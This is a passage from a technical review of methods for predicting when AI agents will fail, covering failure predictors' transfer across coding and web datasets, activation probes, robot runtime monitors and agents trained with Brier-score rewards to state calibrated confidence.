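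An alarm that reflects difficulty also picks the wrong runs to retry. Suppose half the issues are easy, with a 90% chance of success, and half are hard, with a 10% chance. Nine in ten failures then come from hard issues, where a second attempt will probably fail too. The alarm misses all the failures on easy issues, where a second attempt would work 90% of the time.

### What a predictor could take to a new environment

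Neither study tested a predictor in a new environment, so any conclusion about transfer is an inference. If a predictor works mainly by recognizing hard tasks, its usefulness elsewhere depends on whether hard tasks look the same there. Suppose a predictor has learned only that an agent usually fails in one repository and usually succeeds in another. In a third repository, it would probably predict roughly the average success rate in the old data. Its AUROC would fall towards 0.5, and its calibration error would be roughly the difference between the old success rate and the new one.

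Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues fitted predictors on only the issue text and the repository's identity. On new tasks, these had a pooled AUROC of about 0.6, far below the difficulty score's 0.945, so knowing which tasks are hard was much more useful than knowing what hard tasks tend to look like. But they also cite a predictor that used only properties of the task and reached 0.841 on unseen SWE-bench Verified tasks, so some signs of difficulty carry over, at least within a benchmark.

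Tasks that are hard for one agent can also be hard for another. The success rates of the two open-weight models that attempted the same 500 tasks correlated at 0.86. When tasks were ranked by how often one model had solved them relative to the tokens they took, the other model solved about 167 tasks within 2 million tokens, compared with 53 when it tried the tasks in turn. But this failed when the agents were less alike. Qwen3-Coder solved 46 tasks when they were chosen using success rates from the Llama runs, compared with 53 when it started with no information.

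### Fitting on one dataset and testing on another

Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Automata from Agent Traces*, tested transfer directly. They reduced each run to a sequence of activities, such as searching, editing and running code. The latest activity defines the agent's current state, which gives 25 states for SWE-agent. For each state, they measured how often the agent visited it, how long the agent's messages were and how often errors occurred. They also measured how surprising each move was, given the moves in earlier runs, and then used a classifier to predict failure from these features.

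The two coding datasets contain 2,000 runs from SWE-agent and 500 from SWE-smith, a set of synthetic repair tasks. For the last column, the fitting data also include runs from two customer-service datasets.

| Tested on | Fitted on the same dataset | Fitted on the other coding dataset | Fitted on three other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent | 0.780 | 0.715 | 0.765 |
| SWE-smith | 0.681 | 0.648 | 0.682 |

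The classifiers lost 0.03 to 0.07 of AUROC when moved from one coding dataset to the other and almost nothing when fitted on three others, much smaller losses than the inference would suggest. But with a few hundred test runs, the standard error of an AUROC is about 0.03 for SWE-agent and 0.06 for SWE-smith, so these tests cannot distinguish a small loss from none. Cho and colleagues also shuffled the runs before splitting them, which can put attempts at the same task in both the training and test sets and raise the AUROC of classifiers fitted and tested on the same dataset.

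They conclude that the features capture signs of failure that do not depend on the domain, but their own measurements give reason to doubt this. On SWE-agent, failed runs returned to earlier states about twice as often as successful ones (55 times against 25). On WebArena, a set of web browsing tasks, successful runs did so more often (10 times against 6). A classifier that learned from coding runs to treat loops as a sign of failure would tend to rate successful WebArena runs as more likely to fail than unsuccessful ones. The transfer test did not include WebArena or the desktop tasks, where the pattern is also reversed. The relationship between run length and failure showed a similar reversal between GAIA and the function-calling benchmark BFCL.

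The features also describe complete runs. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues reconstructed the method and matched its published AUROC on SWE-agent (0.806 against 0.799), but its within-task AUROC after one turn was 0.507. They also found that testing a predictor a quarter of the way through each run inflates its AUROC, because the number of turns at that point depends on how long the run will last, which an operator watching a live run doesn't know. AUROC was 0.630 with this test and 0.566 when they tested after a fixed number of turns.

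AUROC fell more when predictors were moved between agents. On customer-service tasks that four models had all attempted, it averaged 0.877 when Cho and colleagues fitted and tested a predictor on the same model and 0.786 when they tested it on another. For the worst pair of models, it was 0.54. Because every model attempted the same tasks, these results are little evidence of how a predictor would do on new work.

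### Calibration after the move

Cho and colleagues report only AUROC for these transfers, and the predicted probabilities would almost certainly need correcting. About 75% of the SWE-smith runs succeeded, against 17% of the SWE-agent runs, so the odds of success were about 15 times higher on SWE-smith. If only the success rate changed, an accurate 80% chance of success on SWE-smith would become about 21% on SWE-agent. The classifier also gives extra weight to the rarer outcome during fitting, which makes its raw scores behave as though half of all runs succeeded. Those scores would be too low on SWE-smith and too high on SWE-agent even if the classifier were trained and tested on the same dataset.

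Pan and colleagues did score probabilities after transfer. In their web-agent test, the Brier score hardly changed on a new category of website, and the AUROC of their combined method changed by only 0.0005. Their labels may have helped them avoid part of the difficulty problem. A predictor trained on final outcomes has to predict failure from the first step of a failed run, even if the agent has done nothing wrong yet, which it can only do by recognizing the task. Pan and colleagues instead had a language model find the first uncorrected mistake that led to the failure, and labelled the steps before it as on track. The model's labels agreed with human ones on about 90% of steps.

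With these labels, a rule that stopped runs at a predicted risk of 0.5 stopped about 28% of successful runs, compared with 87% to 93% with labels from final outcomes. The improvement is partly automatic, because labelling fewer steps as failing lowers the predicted risk everywhere. A fairer test sets a separate threshold for each method so that each stops at most 20% of successful runs. In that test, the best version caught about 44% of the failures after the mistake had happened, compared with 40% to 42% for the calibrator that uses token probabilities.

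### Probes of internal activations

A model's activations might contain signs of failure that don't show in its text. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues fitted linear probes to the activations of the two open-weight models after one, three, five and ten turns. Mean within-task AUROC was 0.509 for one model and 0.513 for the other. The sample was large enough to detect a within-task AUROC of about 0.55, so a strong early signal is unlikely, though a weak one is possible. The same probes identified the repository almost perfectly and predicted the length of the text so far. Three simple measures of length had a higher pooled AUROC than the best probe at every point.

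The probe that Mammen and colleagues fitted on Python tasks had an AUROC of 0.784, but that figure pools different tasks, so the probe may simply have recognized which problems were hard. That would still be useful for deciding which answers to check. Both studies tested their probes only on new tasks from familiar benchmarks, so a probe that relied on recognizing the repository could still fail in an unfamiliar one.

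### Robots in altered surroundings

Robotics researchers more often test their alarms under deliberately changed conditions. In *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) built a monitor that raises an alarm when a robot's camera images look unfamiliar and its planned movements are unusually uncertain. They set the alarm thresholds on 10 to 50 successful attempts at each task, then tested the monitor with changes such as different block sizes, moved targets or a rotated rope. They used conformal prediction, which sets a threshold so that only a chosen share of successes under familiar conditions, say 5%, would trigger an alarm. This guarantee assumes that a new success, ranked by how unusual it is, is equally likely to fall anywhere among the old ones. If the blocks change size and every image looks slightly stranger, new successes will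 rank near the top and the guarantee no longer applies. It also doesn't cover missed failures. In tests that mixed familiar and altered conditions, the version with the guarantee caught 72% of failures but raised false alarms on 16% of successful attempts, although the chosen limits averaged 5.5%. The altered conditions probably explain some of the extra false alarms, but the researchers also trained the monitor on the same attempts they used to set the thresholds, which breaks an assumption of their proof. In *ReAP*, Liu, Qing and colleagues (2026) describe a newer monitor that also learns from failed attempts, but they still set its thresholds on successful ones, so its false alarm rate would also depend on how closely new conditions resemble the old.

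## Agents trained to predict their own success

Researchers can train the agent itself to state better probabilities instead of fitting a separate failure predictor. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) rewarded a small agent at every step for how well its stated confidence matched the outcome of the whole run. Calibration error fell by about three quarters or more, largely because the agent learned how rarely it succeeded in its training environment.

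### Rewarding every step for the outcome of the run

The agent was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and most of the live training took place in ALFWorld, the simulated household. At each step the agent picks one action from a list and states its confidence that the whole attempt will succeed. During training it attempts each task six times, with up to 30 steps per attempt. The success or failure of each attempt becomes the label for all its steps, so the method needs no labels beyond the success signal that reinforcement learning already uses.

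The reward for a stated confidence c is

1 − (c − Y)²,

where Y is 1 if the attempt succeeded and 0 if it failed. This is 1 minus the squared difference used in the Brier score. If the true chance of success is p, the expected reward is

p × (1 − (1 − c)²) + (1 − p) × (1 − c²)

= 1 − p(1 − p) − (c − p)².

Only the last term depends on c, so the agent's expected reward is highest when it states c = p. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) had already combined this kind of reward with one for correctness, but only for single answers.

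The training algorithm compares each step with the average for the six attempts. A step gets more credit if its attempt succeeded when others failed, and if its confidence reward is above average. If all six attempts fail, only the confidence reward matters, and it pushes confidence down from the first step of that task onward.

Hathidara never used the Brier reward alone in live training. Two versions added a small bonus for confidences near 50%, to keep the agent from always stating 0% or 100%. The bonus, 0.1 × 4c(1 − c), moves the best answer from p, the probability of success, to (p + 0.2) / 1.4. An agent certain to fail would then do best to state 14%, and one certain to succeed 86%, so the reward itself encourages some miscalibration. Two other versions gave a bonus for confidences far from the group's average.

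### Lower error from lower confidence

Hathidara tested the agents on 128 new ALFWorld tasks. The table counts every step separately, except in the success column. The "format only" agent was trained to complete tasks and to write its confidence in the correct format. "Balanced" means that successes and failures in a group had equal weight.

| Training reward | Attempts that succeeded | Mean confidence | ECE | Brier score | ECE, first three steps |
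|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 20.1% | 0.475 | 0.419 | 0.250 | 0.277 |
| Format only | 18.8% | 0.474 | 0.429 | 0.253 | 0.290 |
| Brier, bonus near 50% | 19.4% | 0.161 | 0.115 | 0.052 | 0.051 |
| Balanced Brier, bonus near 50% | 19.7% | 0.163 | 0.114 | 0.054 | 0.054 |
| Brier, bonus for spread | 18.9% | 0.085 | 0.054 | 0.044 | 0.116 |
| Balanced Brier, bonus for spread | 20.3% | 0.082 | 0.053 | 0.047 | 0.133 |

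The untrained agent succeeded in 20.1% of attempts, but only 5.7% of its steps belonged to successful attempts, so its failed attempts must have averaged about four times as many steps as its successful ones. Training lowered mean confidence from 0.475 to between 0.08 and 0.16, much closer to the correct average of 0.057.

Hathidara points out that much of the drop in ECE and in the Brier score comes from learning this base rate, the share of steps that belong to successful attempts. That share was between 4.6% and 5.7% across the six agents, so always predicting it would have given Brier scores between 0.044 and 0.054. The trained agents' scores cover the same range. In the first three steps, the trained agents did slightly better than a constant prediction, scoring between 0.137 and 0.157 compared with 0.151 to 0.162.

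The two agents with the lowest ECE over all steps were the worst calibrated of the trained agents in the first three steps. Their mean confidence in those steps was 10% to 11%, but 19% to 20% of their attempts succeeded. Late steps of long, failing attempts dominate the overall ECE, and low confidence is nearly always correct in those steps. An operator deciding whether to let a run continue would care more about the early steps.

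Hathidara trained each live agent only once, so some of the differences in results between the rewards may be due to chance. Confidence training can go wrong in a single run. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) describes training runs in which a 3-billion-parameter model's average confidence stayed near 0.1 for hundreds of steps while its accuracy improved. The problem did not recur when the researchers repeated the runs.

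### Recognizing hard tasks sooner

The trained agents got better at ranking steps. In the first three steps, their AUROC rose from 0.689 to between 0.737 and 0.790, while the format-only agent reached 0.708. Of the 10% of early steps with the highest confidence, 56% to 66% belonged to successful attempts, up from 49% before training.

Training made the clearest difference at the first step, when the agent has seen the task but has had no feedback from the environment. AUROC there rose from 0.562 to between 0.642 and 0.700. Before training, the agent gave a confidence of exactly 50% at the first step of all 64 tasks in a check where Hathidara had it always choose its most likely output.

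Training did not clearly improve the agents' ability to tell successful from failed attempts at the same task. Within-task AUROC in the first three steps was 0.606 before training and between 0.585 and 0.661 after it, and no version met the criterion Hathidara had set in advance. Only 7 to 13 tasks had both successes and failures before and after training, so the test could have missed a moderate improvement.

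The untrained agent already ranked tasks well once it had received some feedback, with a between-task AUROC of 0.825 over the first three steps. If an operator kept only the half of the tasks with the highest early confidence, 36.2% of attempts would succeed with the untrained agent and 34.9% to 36.2% with the trained ones. The training would therefore not help an operator who can wait three steps before choosing between tasks.

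### What the step number already reveals

Hathidara also trained agents on recorded runs from ALFWorld, TextWorld (a set of text adventure games) and WebShop (the simulated online store). Each game had only one recorded run, so the results can't separate hard tasks from bad attempts. The table gives the AUROC of several signals, including a predictor that used only the step number and the length of the agent's output.

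| Environment | Confidence, untrained | Confidence, trained | Step number and output length | Token entropy, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 0.517 | 0.681 | 0.787 | 0.741 |
| TextWorld | 0.578 | 0.722 | 0.855 | 0.667 |
| WebShop | 0.462 | 0.850 | 0.799 | 0.806 |

The predictor that ignored confidence beat the trained agent in two of the three environments. The trained agent scored higher in WebShop, but the recordings there contained only about 20 successful steps, and the interval for its AUROC (0.773 to 0.910) includes the simple predictor's score. Training still taught the agent more than step counting. After Hathidara removed the part of the trained confidence that step number and length could explain, its AUROC was 0.626, 0.677 and 0.811 in the three environments.

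The step number predicts the outcome because failed attempts run longer here, as they did on GAIA. In the live ALFWorld tests, the step number alone had an AUROC of 0.817 over all the untrained agent's steps, but 0.499, no better than guessing, over the first three steps.

The meaning of a step count also depends on the agent. In *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (2025), failed runs on SWE-bench Lite were about 20 steps longer than successful ones for two coding agents and 49 steps longer for a third. Of these agents, SWE-agent usually took two to three times as many steps as OpenHands, so a step count that suggests an OpenHands run is failing could be normal for SWE-agent.

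Token entropy, in the last column, measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, and low entropy counts as confidence. On ALFWorld, the untrained model's token entropy ranked steps better than the trained model's stated confidence did. Training made entropy worse at ranking steps because it concentrated the model's probability on fewer tokens, even on steps that led to failure. After training, entropy's AUROC was 0.660 on ALFWorld, 0.399 on TextWorld and 0.430 on WebShop.

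A calibrator fitted before training can degrade in the same way. *Test-Time Confidence Adaptation under RL-Induced Trajectory Shift* (2026) reports how six confidence estimators fitted on a base model performed after reinforcement learning changed the model. On Natural Questions, the AUROC of Holistic Trajectory Calibration, which uses 48 features, fell from 0.765 to 0.675. Three others that use fine-grained information from the run lost 24% to 34% of their AUROC, and one of them ended at 0.491. Two that depend less on such details held steady or improved. An operator who trains an agent further, even to improve its stated confidence, should therefore recheck any separate monitor.

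### Trained again in a second environment

Under the heading "Transfer to a second environment", Hathidara describes repeating the live training in TextWorld with a new agent instead of reusing the ALFWorld agent. The new agent started from the untrained model and learned from TextWorld's own outcomes, so the experiment tests whether the training method works in a second environment.

In Hathidara's study, the share of successful attempts rose from 14.6% to 26.2%. Within-task AUROC improved by 0.265 at the first step and by 0.070 over the first three, then the gain faded. But an agent trained only on success and format did about as well over the first three steps (0.517 against 0.506), so Hathidara does not attribute the gain to the calibration reward. Live training in WebShop was inconclusive because success on held-out tasks was 0.9% before training and 1.6% after it, and only two or three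 tasks had both a success and a failure.

Nobody calibrated an agent in one of these environments and then tested it in another without retraining, so what follows is inference. Suppose an agent learns in ALFWorld, where 20% of attempts succeed, and its early confidence averages 20%. If it moved to an environment where 70% succeed and its confidence didn't change, it would be underconfident by 50 percentage points. An operator who hands a run to a person whenever the agent's confidence is below 50% would hand over most runs, although 70% of runs there succeed. Likewise, an agent trained where 70% succeed would be overconfident by 50 points where 20% do.

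If the success rate were the only difference, the correction based on Bayes' rule would fix this. The agent might also adjust somewhat on its own. One of the search agents trained by Xuan and colleagues raised its confidence when it got a better search engine. However, those search agents had trained on questions with varied outcomes, while Hathidara's agent trained on a pool of only 45 tasks in one household simulator.

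Longer tasks add a second risk. Successful ALFWorld attempts took about seven steps, assuming failed ones used all 30. An agent that learns to lower its confidence after ten steps would be too pessimistic on a coding task that needs sixty and is going well. This is probably the smaller of the two risks for the first Brier version, whose mean confidence was only slightly higher over the first three steps (19%) than over all steps (16%).

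### Self-judgment on unfamiliar data

The closest evidence comes from agents and models that learned to judge their own answers on some datasets and were then tested on others. Zhu trained SQL agents on problems from Spider and OmniSQL, and tested them on several versions of Spider and on Bird-Dev, a separate and harder benchmark. Results on Spider and Bird-Dev differ in a way that the published averages obscure. The next table shows results for a 3-billion-parameter agent that wrote one query, saw the result and judged its answer. The approval rates are calculated from Zhu's accuracy and error figures.

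| Benchmark | Agent | Answers right | Answers approved | Judgments that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spider-Dev | Untrained | 65% | 81% | 71% |
| | Trained for accuracy and self-judgment | 81% | 95% | 85% |
| Bird-Dev | Untrained | 35% | 54% | 76% |
| | Trained for accuracy and self-judgment | 46% | 75% | 70% |

After training, the agent judged its answers more accurately on Spider-Dev but less accurately on Bird-Dev, where the gap between its approvals and its right answers grew from 18 points to 29. It had learned to approve most answers, which leads to few wrong judgments on Spider-Dev, where 81% of its answers were right, but many on Bird-Dev, where 46% were. An agent trained for accuracy alone judged 72% of its Bird-Dev answers correctly, so the reward for self-judgment did not help there. This is an example of the problem expected from the inference above, although the agent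 wrote only one query per question and gave a yes or no instead of a probability.

Results for single answers without tools are more encouraging. In *CALIBER* (2026), models trained to state their confidence on mathematics problems were then tested on GPQA, TriviaQA and SimpleQA. Both the 7-billion and the 30-billion-parameter model had lower ECE on GPQA and TriviaQA than with the best method that trains a single confidence. *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (2026) reports that training raised the correlation between models' confidence and accuracy from 0.04 to 0.73. That figure comes from test splits of the datasets, so it doesn't show how the models would do on a new kind of question.

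A separate predictor might also transfer to new tasks more easily than the agent's own confidence. In *Divergent Paths*, Gill, Gogia and Guzmán (2026) treat each run as a path through a space of actions and observations. Their classifiers, one for each task, predicted the outcomes of new runs of that task with an AUROC of up to 0.95. Runs can therefore contain information that distinguishes good attempts from bad ones, which Hathidara's agents mostly failed to use. Their general model, Precog-RM, also worked on unseen tasks and agents, but it needs a few labelled examples. They used it to stop unpromising attempts during training, which cut computation by up to 47.3% on customer-service tasks.

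As of December 2026, no published study seems to have trained an agent's confidence on the outcomes of whole runs in one environment and measured its calibration in another without further training. Hathidara's setup would make this easy to try, because the ALFWorld agents already exist and TextWorld has a test set. The results would need to be compared with two simple baselines: one that always gives the success rate on TextWorld, and one that uses only the step number.
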